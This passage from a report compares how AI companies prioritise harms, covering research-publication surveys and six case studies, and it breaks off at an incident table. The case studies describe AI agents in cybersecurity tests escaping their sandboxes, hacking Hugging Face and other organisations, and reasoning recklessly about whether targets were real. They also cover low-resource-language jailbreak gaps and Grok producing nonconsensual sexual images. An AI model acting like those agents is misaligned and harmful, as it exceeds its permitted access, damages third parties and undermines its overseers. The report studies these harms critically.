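Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as bioweapons, so their scores can't show whether the effort that once went into bias reporting moved to preventing catastrophes, moved to making better products, or wasn't redirected to anything specific.

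### Research from five companies

Research papers cover a wider range of harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classifies 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. The papers come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, safety and reliability make up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies don't neglect the subject as a whole.

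A language model sorted the safety papers into eight topics. Company work increasingly concentrated on two of them, alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and testing, most of it before release. Company work on ethics and bias declined until, according to the paper, only academic researchers gave the topic attention.

Some of that decline may come from a change in how papers are labelled. Each paper could have only one topic, so a paper on training a chatbot to be harmless would count as alignment even if one aim was to make its answers less prejudiced. The researchers observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality. Their sample excludes the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models, but such reports also became less detailed about bias at several companies, so relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

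The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks. These words appeared in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). The totals include all papers on generative AI, even those unrelated to safety. Dividing each topic's count by these totals shows where companies and universities differ.

| Topic | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
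|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Disclosure, standards and audits | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, but gave misinformation only about a third as much. A customer quickly notices when a coding assistant makes mistakes, while misinformation and phishing mostly hurt people other than the user. The economic view predicts this difference, but it doesn't show in the overall figures of 4% and 6%. Without accuracy, the company share drops to about 3% and the university share to about 5%.

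These percentages are based on small counts. Companies wrote the equivalent of 24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, so a few more papers could change the comparison. The search terms were also narrow. Those for medicine, such as "hospital" and "clinician", would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients.

None of the papers on persuasion and flattery dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, even though lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm had already drawn attention to some people harmed in these ways. Perhaps publicity influences products more than research. Companies may also have studied the problem privately, since a published finding about addictive chatbots would help anyone suing them.

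*Real-World Gaps* attributes the companies' choices both to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts existential risk first. Its counts can't separate these causes, because alignment research makes a chatbot more useful to customers and is also what many people who fear a catastrophe want companies to do.

### Commercial incentives within catastrophe research

One way to separate them is to look only at research on large-scale risks and see which parts of it companies choose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The work was uneven across the study's categories.

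| Area of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of AI that are safer by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Building small misaligned models in order to study them | 1 |
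| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each area: reputation, regulation, and making the product more useful. All three favor training with human feedback. Researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots far more helpful and less likely to insult their users.

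Harm is also hard to trace when several companies' systems cause an accident together. Nobody may be able to tell which developer is to blame, so each has less to gain from preventing it. A company can also have a financial reason not to build a deceptive model in order to study it. The results could encourage new regulation, and a court might more readily find the company negligent if it had known about a danger and failed to prevent it.

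These findings support both the economic view and the concerns of those most worried about catastrophe. Companies published most where safety work also improved the product, but little or nothing on some of the problems that could matter most if a model turned against its developers. A large safety programme evidently doesn't guarantee that a company works on the worst risks.

Interpretability fits the economic account less well. Customers seldom see the results, though the work may attract talented staff and could eventually make models easier to improve. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may be the reason. This is some evidence that a company's research depends on its convictions as well as its incentives.

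Delaney and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the incentives and had no independent measure of them, so their explanation may fit the counts better than it should. Their search rules also missed some work, including all the papers from a Google DeepMind team that studied how several AI systems interact. The study covers only large-scale risks, so it can't be used to compare them with discrimination or fraud.

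### Conference papers on safety, catastrophe and race

Silva and Oduro's survey makes that comparison possible, but for the whole field, not just for companies. It covers 69,290 papers from conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out papers that might be about safety or ethics. A second model then checked how central that subject was to each paper and recorded the kinds of harm the abstract mentioned.

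The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers also increased over that period, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between about 5% and 7%. In 2025 it was 6.0%, just below safety's. The counts don't show safety replacing ethics, though ethics might have grown faster without safety research.

Only 11.3% of AI safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of AI ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities.

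The definitions produce part of this result. Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow meaning of safety found in frontier safety frameworks. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counted as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem in frontier models. This excluded many papers on race from the safety group.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers count as safety. The other two are stronger because they use all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their label. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts describe racial harm in the language of safety, and 55% of the 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all papers in the survey.

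How many papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences as Silva and Oduro, using a broader definition of safety that included making models robust and explaining their decisions. Of the 1,882 papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% that way. For ethics, the two methods agreed on 81%.

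The survey is also evidence against the claim that research on catastrophic risks crowds out everything else. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming (a model hiding what it is trying to do), dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Fairness and discrimination account for 1,778 papers, more than sixty times as many. Most safety papers are about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or attacking them to find their weaknesses.

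Catastrophe gets more attention than the figure of 28 suggests. Many people work on interpretability or alignment because they hope it will prevent a disaster, even if their abstracts don't mention one. Safety researchers also publish a lot outside conferences, on company websites and as preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). But the critics' claim was about what the field treats as worth studying, and in the conference papers, which are a large part of its published work, explicit research on catastrophe is rarer than research on discrimination.

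Ethics research also covers some topics far more than others. The survey found 949 ethics papers mainly on privacy, 58 on labour and data work, and 42 on the Global South or decolonial perspectives. People in poorer countries therefore receive little attention even in the field that critics would expect to study them, so the narrow definition of safety can't be the only reason they are neglected.

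All these counts are based on titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that discuss race only in the main text. The language models' labels also contain errors. One author reviewed 131 cases in which the main models and a second system disagreed, and agreed with the main models in 73%. The labels for race and social harm were more consistent than the labels for whether a paper was mainly about safety or ethics.

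The survey doesn't separate AI companies' staff from other authors, and most of the authors probably work elsewhere. Even in the *Real-World Gaps* sample, which covered five of the largest AI companies and only six universities, the universities produced more than twice as many papers. Silva and Oduro's results support the critics' claim that safety researchers seldom discuss race, but they are weak evidence about how a company chooses to spend its own money.

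### Two fields that rarely meet

The division between safety and ethics research could still affect companies, because researchers often move between universities and company labs. If people trained in one field know little about the other, a company that hires mostly from one field could unintentionally miss harms.

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between safety and ethics research by tracing chains of co-authors. They found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, the figure was 21.5%, so the separation is real but not enormous.

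They also warn that the connection depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the same authors lie on 53% of the routes when the field labels are shuffled, so most of the dependence comes from a few very prolific people and would exist in some form however the fields were divided.

A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), examined whether researchers engage with the other field's ideas, even if they never write papers together. It covered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers, including work that safety labs had published on their own websites. A language model processed the full text of nearly all of them and scored how seriously each one dealt with the other field. It rated 95.4% as disengaged,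 meaning they neither engaged closely with the other field's positions nor combined its concerns with their own. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics.

Open hostility was rare. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, most of them from ethics, while 59 seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems. Most researchers in these fields ignore the dispute, although it looks fierce in newspaper coverage. These categories are somewhat uncertain because the researchers who scored the papers at first agreed only moderately with the language model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figure is not a fully independent check.

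Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the topics that AI ethics and AI safety study. Both fields work on explaining models' decisions, designing reliable tests and improving governance. Ethics researchers do most of the research on labour conditions and on how people can challenge automated decisions, while safety researchers do most of the research on collusion between AI agents. Hardly any safety research uses participatory methods, in which the people affected help shape the work.

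That supports the critics' point about who takes part, but separation between the fields alone isn't evidence of bias. Researchers in two fields that had sensibly divided the work would also cite their own field more than the other. Co-authorship data also can't show whether any team inside a company is responsible for a problem that belongs to both fields, such as the toxicity filters that hurt speakers of African American English.

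### Unpublished work, spending and results

Companies don't publish everything they learn. Delaney and colleagues note that details of a safeguard can help attackers defeat it, that a useful technique can help competitors, and that staff may not want the trouble of writing a paper. They suspect that research on robustness is especially likely to stay private. *Real-World Gaps* found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which may partly reflect a decision to protect its commercial position. A company may therefore publish fewer papers on a harm because it has become more secretive, even if it is doing just as much work.

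Secrecy distorts comparisons when it affects some subjects more than others. Suppose a company does 100 studies of alignment and 100 of discrimination, but publishes 60 on alignment and only 15 on discrimination because its lawyers object to the rest. Its publications would suggest that it cares four times as much about alignment. If it instead hid its bioweapons research and advertised its work on fairness, its publications would overstate its concern for fairness relative to bioweapons.

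Counting papers is also a poor way to estimate spending, because a short paper by two people counts as much as one that took a team a year and a great deal of computing power. Dividing credit among co-authors' institutions doesn't solve this, because the division doesn't reflect what the work cost. Even with accurate spending figures, researchers would have to compare them with the harm burden, the total harm each group suffers, to show that a company had neglected anyone.

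Research also protects people only when someone acts on it. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a developer described its tests, not how good the tests were or whether the developer fixed the problems it found. A company could earn the top score by reporting in detail that its model works badly for speakers of a minority language, and then release the model unchanged. Another company could fix the same fault without publishing anything. The patients whom the health algorithm passed over needed a change to the software, but a count of papers would have included only the article that exposed the fault.

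## How companies responded to different groups of victims

The table follows particular harms to six groups from the first warning to the company's response, as one way to find out whether companies change anything for the people they hurt. A company "could have known" about a harm from the earliest date when a news report, a study or its own records described it in the company's product or a very similar one.

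| Victims | When the company could have known | When it acted | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors and suicidal users of Character.AI and ChatGPT | March 2023, after a death linked to another company's chatbot | October 2024 (Character.AI); September 2025 (OpenAI) | Lawsuits by parents | Parental controls, a retrained ChatGPT, and an end to open-ended chats for under-18s on Character.AI |
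| Women and children in sexualised images made with Grok | May 2025 | January 2026 | Government threats and bans | Limits on editing photos of real people |
| Speakers of less-resourced languages | 2023 | Gradually, by 2026 | No single event | Little or no gap in refusals in several leading models, but wide gaps in many smaller ones |
| Neighbours of xAI's data centre in Memphis | August 2024 | January to July 2025 | A local campaign, permit rules and a threatened lawsuit | Fewer turbines and better pollution controls in Memphis, but new turbines in Mississippi |
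| Data labellers and content moderators | 2018 | 2020, for Facebook's American moderators | A lawsuit | $52 million for the Americans, but a long court fight for the Kenyans |
| Organisations hacked by AI agents during tests | January 2026 (Anthropic); May 2026 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | A security alert at OpenAI; OpenAI's disclosure at Anthropic | Paused tests and training, closer monitoring and outside investigations |

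These six cases are well documented and cover different kinds of victims, but they are a poor sample. The table includes only harms that somebody noticed, and any bias may be worst for harms that nobody has noticed. The cases also differ in how much damage the harm did and how hard it was to fix, so a quick response to a hacked company and a slow one to a data labeller don't prove that the AI company valued the labeller less. Six cases are also too few to show how often companies neglect a group. They can still disprove sweeping claims, such as that companies never protect people who can't sue, and they show what happened just before each company acted.

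### Minors and suicidal users

In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app. Companies with similar products then had reason to check them for the same danger.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented personalities. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, point out that a relationship like this can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A test that judges replies one at a time can therefore miss the danger.

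Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. In December, days after two more families sued, it announced parental controls and a separate model for teenagers. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with several families.

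OpenAI followed a similar course. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company had recorded warning signs before he died. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the lawsuit and launched them in September.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many other users might be at risk. In a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the first and third groups would each include roughly 1.2 million people, and the second roughly 560,000.

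The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in crisis. OpenAI chose the definitions used in the estimates, and warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

OpenAI published the estimates alongside an updated model. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The lawsuits were about a few named teenagers, but the improved model also helps other users. When one precaution covers both groups, responding to salient victims can also protect dispersed ones.

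Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats is harder to judge. It removes a danger, but it may also take away something lonely teenagers found comforting, and any teenagers it left worse off would be difficult to count.

### Women and children in Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would alter photos of women to show them in underwear when users asked. That August, reporters at The Verge found that xAI's new image and video generator made topless videos of Taylor Swift. Jiao and colleagues describe an earlier case, from 2023, in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where schoolboys used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of girls in their school. The girls had never used the app, so controls meant to protect its users could not have helped them.

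Requests of this kind surged on X in late December 2025, soon after the site made it easier to edit pictures other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group couldn't tell from the sample how many of the adults were real people who had not consented.

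xAI first responded on January 9, 2026, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Britain's prime minister had threatened action the day before, and the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. The prime minister's office objected that the change merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On January 14, the day that California's attorney general announced another investigation, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

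X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. The rule depends on the user's location, so someone in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in a country that has one. This suggests that sympathy for victims was not the main motive.

The new limits only partly worked. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it still often produced sexualised images of them, even when they told it that the person in the photo didn't consent. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal may shorten the harm, but it happens only after someone has made and posted the image.

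Some of the women spoke publicly, and one, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI the day after the January 14 announcement. Most of the people in the images were unknown to the public, but the main restriction covered them too, again because a single safeguard protected everyone.

### Speakers of less-resourced languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training a model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of how well safeguards work in such languages. In a 2023 experiment, harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. Another early test, MultiJail, found that users were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content in low-resource languages.

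*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail in May 2026 with 13 newer models, collecting 81,900 responses in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. On average, 24.5% of responses in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource languages.

Most of the models had no meaningful gap. Lee and colleagues say that the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had gaps within one percentage point. In their detailed results, the gaps for OpenAI and Anthropic were at most half a point, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in low-resource languages. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for a small model from the Korean company LG and 17.4 for Meta's small Llama 3.1. The average gap for the other ten models was about zero.

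A July test, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores across four languages, including English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which means it averaged about 0.49 in the other three.

Results for African languages are less reassuring. *LSR* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Its requests were worded as a native speaker might write them, whereas MultiJail translates its requests from English and mostly tests widely spoken languages. Companies may have made more progress on the languages and phrasings in well-known tests than on others.

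*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and isiZulu. It scored each reply out of 100 for how well it handled the risk and for the quality of its language. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
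| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash run on their makers' servers, while anyone can download the other three models. OpenAI and Google each have one model of each kind, and for both companies the safety gap is much wider in the downloadable one. Those models are smaller, so they may know less of each language. People who can't afford better models may still have to rely on them. An OpenAI model judged all the replies, which could have favoured OpenAI's own models.

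Azime and colleagues also found that a weak model sometimes failed to help with a harmful request only because its reply was garbled or incomplete. Such a reply would count as a success if evaluators only counted harmful answers. The same problem could make some models look safer than they are in the MultiJail comparison.

Even for the best two models, the gap in language quality is much larger than the gap in safety. One explanation is that the two gaps hurt different people. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but not in Zulu, an attacker could use Zulu to hurt people anywhere, whereas bad Zulu mainly hurts Zulu speakers. A company worried about catastrophe, or about its customers in rich countries, has a strong reason to close the safety gap and a weaker one to improve the model's Zulu. But fluent Zulu may also be harder to teach than refusals, because it takes more Zulu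 text.

Poor answers can be dangerous in themselves. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-OSS 20B, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. The victim in such a case is the Hausa-speaking user, and making the model refuse harmful requests more often wouldn't help.

No well-known victim or lawsuit prompted the improvement since 2023. Researchers' tests and better training for customers around the world probably helped. Of the six cases, this is the clearest evidence that a dispersed group can get more protection without a famous victim, although much of that protection may come from precautions that also protect everyone else.

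### Neighbours of data centres

Some harms come from building and running an AI model rather than from its outputs. In 2024, xAI opened a large data centre in a disused factory in southwest Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood already surrounded by heavy industry. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants.

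In August 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department to look into xAI's turbines, which had no air permits. Officials had treated them as temporary equipment that could run without a permit for up to a year. xAI applied for a permit in January 2025. That spring, the Law Center photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, 33 of them giving off heat. It estimated that the turbines could emit more than 1,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably making the site the city's largest industrial source.

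The harm the turbines did is harder to quantify. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but did not measure ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. Even with better measurements, a resident with asthma would struggle to prove that xAI's turbines caused a particular attack, because the area has many other sources of pollution.

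The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue xAI. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, with pollution controls. xAI had already begun to remove some turbines after a new substation connected the site to the grid, so it may have reduced the pollution partly because it no longer needed their power.

xAI then put more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for its next data centre. The US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that large turbines like these need air permits even when they are temporary. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and the NAACP sued over the site in April. As with Meta's scam advertisements, protecting people in one place may have moved some of the harm to another.

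This case only partly fits Hamilton's finding that hazardous-waste firms avoided communities likely to organise. Residents of southwest Memphis had helped to defeat a planned oil pipeline in 2021, but xAI still came. An empty factory and the chance to build quickly may have mattered more to the company than avoiding opposition. After residents organised again, they got conditions attached to xAI's permit, which a less organised community might not have.

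### Workers who label data and review content

Companies pay people to label examples of hate speech, abuse and violence so that software can learn to recognise them, and pay others to remove such material from social networks. An American moderator sued Facebook in September 2018, saying the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. From then on, any company that hired people for similar work could have known about the danger.

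TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, in 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and suicide, and their labels helped OpenAI build a filter to keep similar text from ChatGPT's users. Sama's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Several told TIME that the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama said that it offered them counselling, and OpenAI said that it took the mental health of contractors' staff very seriously.

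Labelling sensitive content for OpenAI was a safety measure for customers, but it exposed third parties, the workers at Sama, to harm. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, and later stopped labelling sensitive content altogether. That ended the exposure at Sama, but some workers lost their jobs, and it was unclear who would do the work instead. OpenAI announced no compensation for the people who had already done it.

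The case of Facebook's moderators shows how much victims' location can matter. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, provide counselling, and change its software, for example by muting videos by default. Moderators in Kenya began suing in 2022. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because the moderators' employer was Sama, an outsourcing company. Kenya's Court of Appeal did not reject that argument until September 2024. By the end of that year, a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of the Kenyan moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

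Both groups did similar work for the same company. Contractors also employed most of the American moderators, so outsourcing alone doesn't explain the difference. The cost of a lawsuit probably explains part of it, which supports the economic view's claim that the internalization rate can be lower for people in poorer countries.

### Organisations hacked during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had used the internet when it shouldn't have. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed.

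Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, after agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and admitted its role on July 21.

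The alarm came eight weeks after the first warning, but the public admission followed only two days later. By then the agents also threatened OpenAI, and the victim was a well-known company that had already called in law enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives soon demanded more details. OpenAI published a full technical report in August.

The break-in also showed that OpenAI protected its customers better than outsiders. It had run the test without many of the safeguards it gives ChatGPT's users. OpenAI later reran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Leaving some safeguards off made sense because the test was meant to find out what the models could do without them. But that doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning, which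 OpenAI already did for much of its other work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted it more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day, the company found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in attacks going back to April. In the worst case, they accessed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed the attacks.

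Anthropic's disclosure is notable because it told victims who didn't know they had been harmed, and so couldn't complain, sue or call a reporter. It may have acted out of principle, or it may have feared that somebody else would find the attacks now that others were looking. The delay also matters, because the company already held the records but didn't find the attacks in them until a rival's scandal gave it a reason to look.

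In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth attack, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had described the attacks as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate.

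*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had disclosed two more escapes. By October, the European Union's AI Office was making inquiries, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), although lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU was assessing the two companies' replies as of December 6, and that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

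### The identifiable victim effect

Salient victims may get more help because of what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1968, observing that people will send money to save one named girl but care much less about a tax that would prevent many deaths among strangers.

In 2003, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested whether people give more to a victim who has already been chosen, even when they know only the victim's number. They gave money to everyone in a group, then took it away from half of them at random. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. Some drew their victim's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave more, although nobody learned anything else about the victim.

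Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published a better-known experiment in *Sympathy and Callousness* in 2007. Participants had just earned $5 and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics apparently made people less generous to Rokia.

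Later evidence is much weaker. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed those results and found signs that journals had favoured positive findings. They then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, however, and people may behave differently when the money is real.

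Even if the failed replication is right, dispersed victims wouldn't be much better off. Maier and colleagues suggest that people offer about as much help to many victims as to one. If a company's managers were as concerned about 1.2 million users in crisis as about one suicidal teenager, each of those users would still get far less concern than the teenager.

### Sympathy, lawsuits and regulators

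An identifiable victim can put a company at legal risk even if nobody there sympathizes with the person, because a lawsuit generally needs a plaintiff who can show an injury. Regulators and legislators also find it easier to act when they can point to a specific case.

The cases involving chatbots and suicide don't distinguish between these explanations, because the companies faced bad publicity and legal danger at the same time. The public learned about Setzer and Raine largely through their parents' lawsuits. The parents also testified before the US Senate in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Sympathy may have mattered mostly because it moved legislators, who could make the companies act.

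Regulators seem to have mattered most in Grok's case. Women had complained publicly for days before xAI did anything. It introduced its first restriction after government threats, and part of a later restriction applied only where the law required it. In Memphis, xAI got its permit after months of pressure from residents, which was effective because of permit rules.

The case of the Kenyan labellers comes closest to testing whether sympathy alone changes what a company does. TIME's report was detailed and widely read, but OpenAI faced little legal danger over another company's staff in another country, and it offered the labellers no compensation. By contrast, the makers of face-analysis software improved their products after bad publicity, although no court ordered them to. The changes also benefited their customers, while better pay for labellers would mainly have added to OpenAI's costs.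 On this evidence, publicity without legal pressure works best when the company gains from the remedy.

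## How the bias could be measured

The six cases show that companies treat victims differently, but they don't show whether any group got too little protection for the harm it faced. That depends on what else the company could have done with its money. A good measure of priority bias therefore compares how much harm one more dollar of safety spending would prevent for each of two groups.

Suppose an extra dollar spent protecting an image model's customers would avert $1 of harm, while an extra dollar spent protecting the strangers in its pictures would avert $3. The ratio is 3, so the company could prevent more harm by shifting spending from protecting customers to protecting strangers. It is acting as though harm to a stranger counted a third as much as the same harm to a customer. If the ratio were 1, the company would have no priority bias between the two groups, however much it spent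 on each.

Under the internalization model, the ratio equals the internalization rate for customers divided by the rate for strangers. With the rates of 81% and 4% in the earlier example, it is about 20. The ratio will also be lower if a company cares about strangers, and higher if it has never noticed the harm to them. The ratio measures how much less one group counts in practice, but explaining why requires other evidence.

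If the company spends nothing on strangers, the ratio gives only a lower limit on the bias. A ratio of 3 could then come from a company that counts harm to strangers at a quarter of its real size or from one that ignores it completely.

### Why equal budgets are the wrong test

A company can divide its safety budget equally and still be biased. In the earlier formula, spending x cuts a harm of size H to H/(1+x). Suppose customers face a harm of 100, strangers face a harm of 400, and the company has 28 units to spend.

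| How the company divides the money | Spent on customers | Spent on strangers | Total harm that remains | Ratio (strangers to customers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 14 | 14 | 33.3 | 4 |
| In proportion to the harm | 5.6 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0.32 |
| So as to leave the least harm | 9 | 19 | 30 | 1 |

Equal budgets give harm to strangers a quarter as much weight. Budgets proportional to the harm overcorrect, favouring strangers by about three to one.

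Proportional budgets fail here because, under the formula, a given sum removes the same share of a harm whatever its size. A content filter works roughly like this, since it costs about as much to build for ten million users as for one million. But twice as many complaints need about twice as many human reviewers, so proportional spending could be right for human review. Anyone comparing budgets with harm therefore has to specify the kind of safeguard.

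### What incident databases record

Either way, the harm burden has to be measured first, and nobody has done that for AI. The closest substitute is a list of reported incidents. Volunteers send news stories and other reports to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker then uses a language model to sort the incidents by type, cause and severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the totals for the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on June 10, 2026.

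| Type of incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
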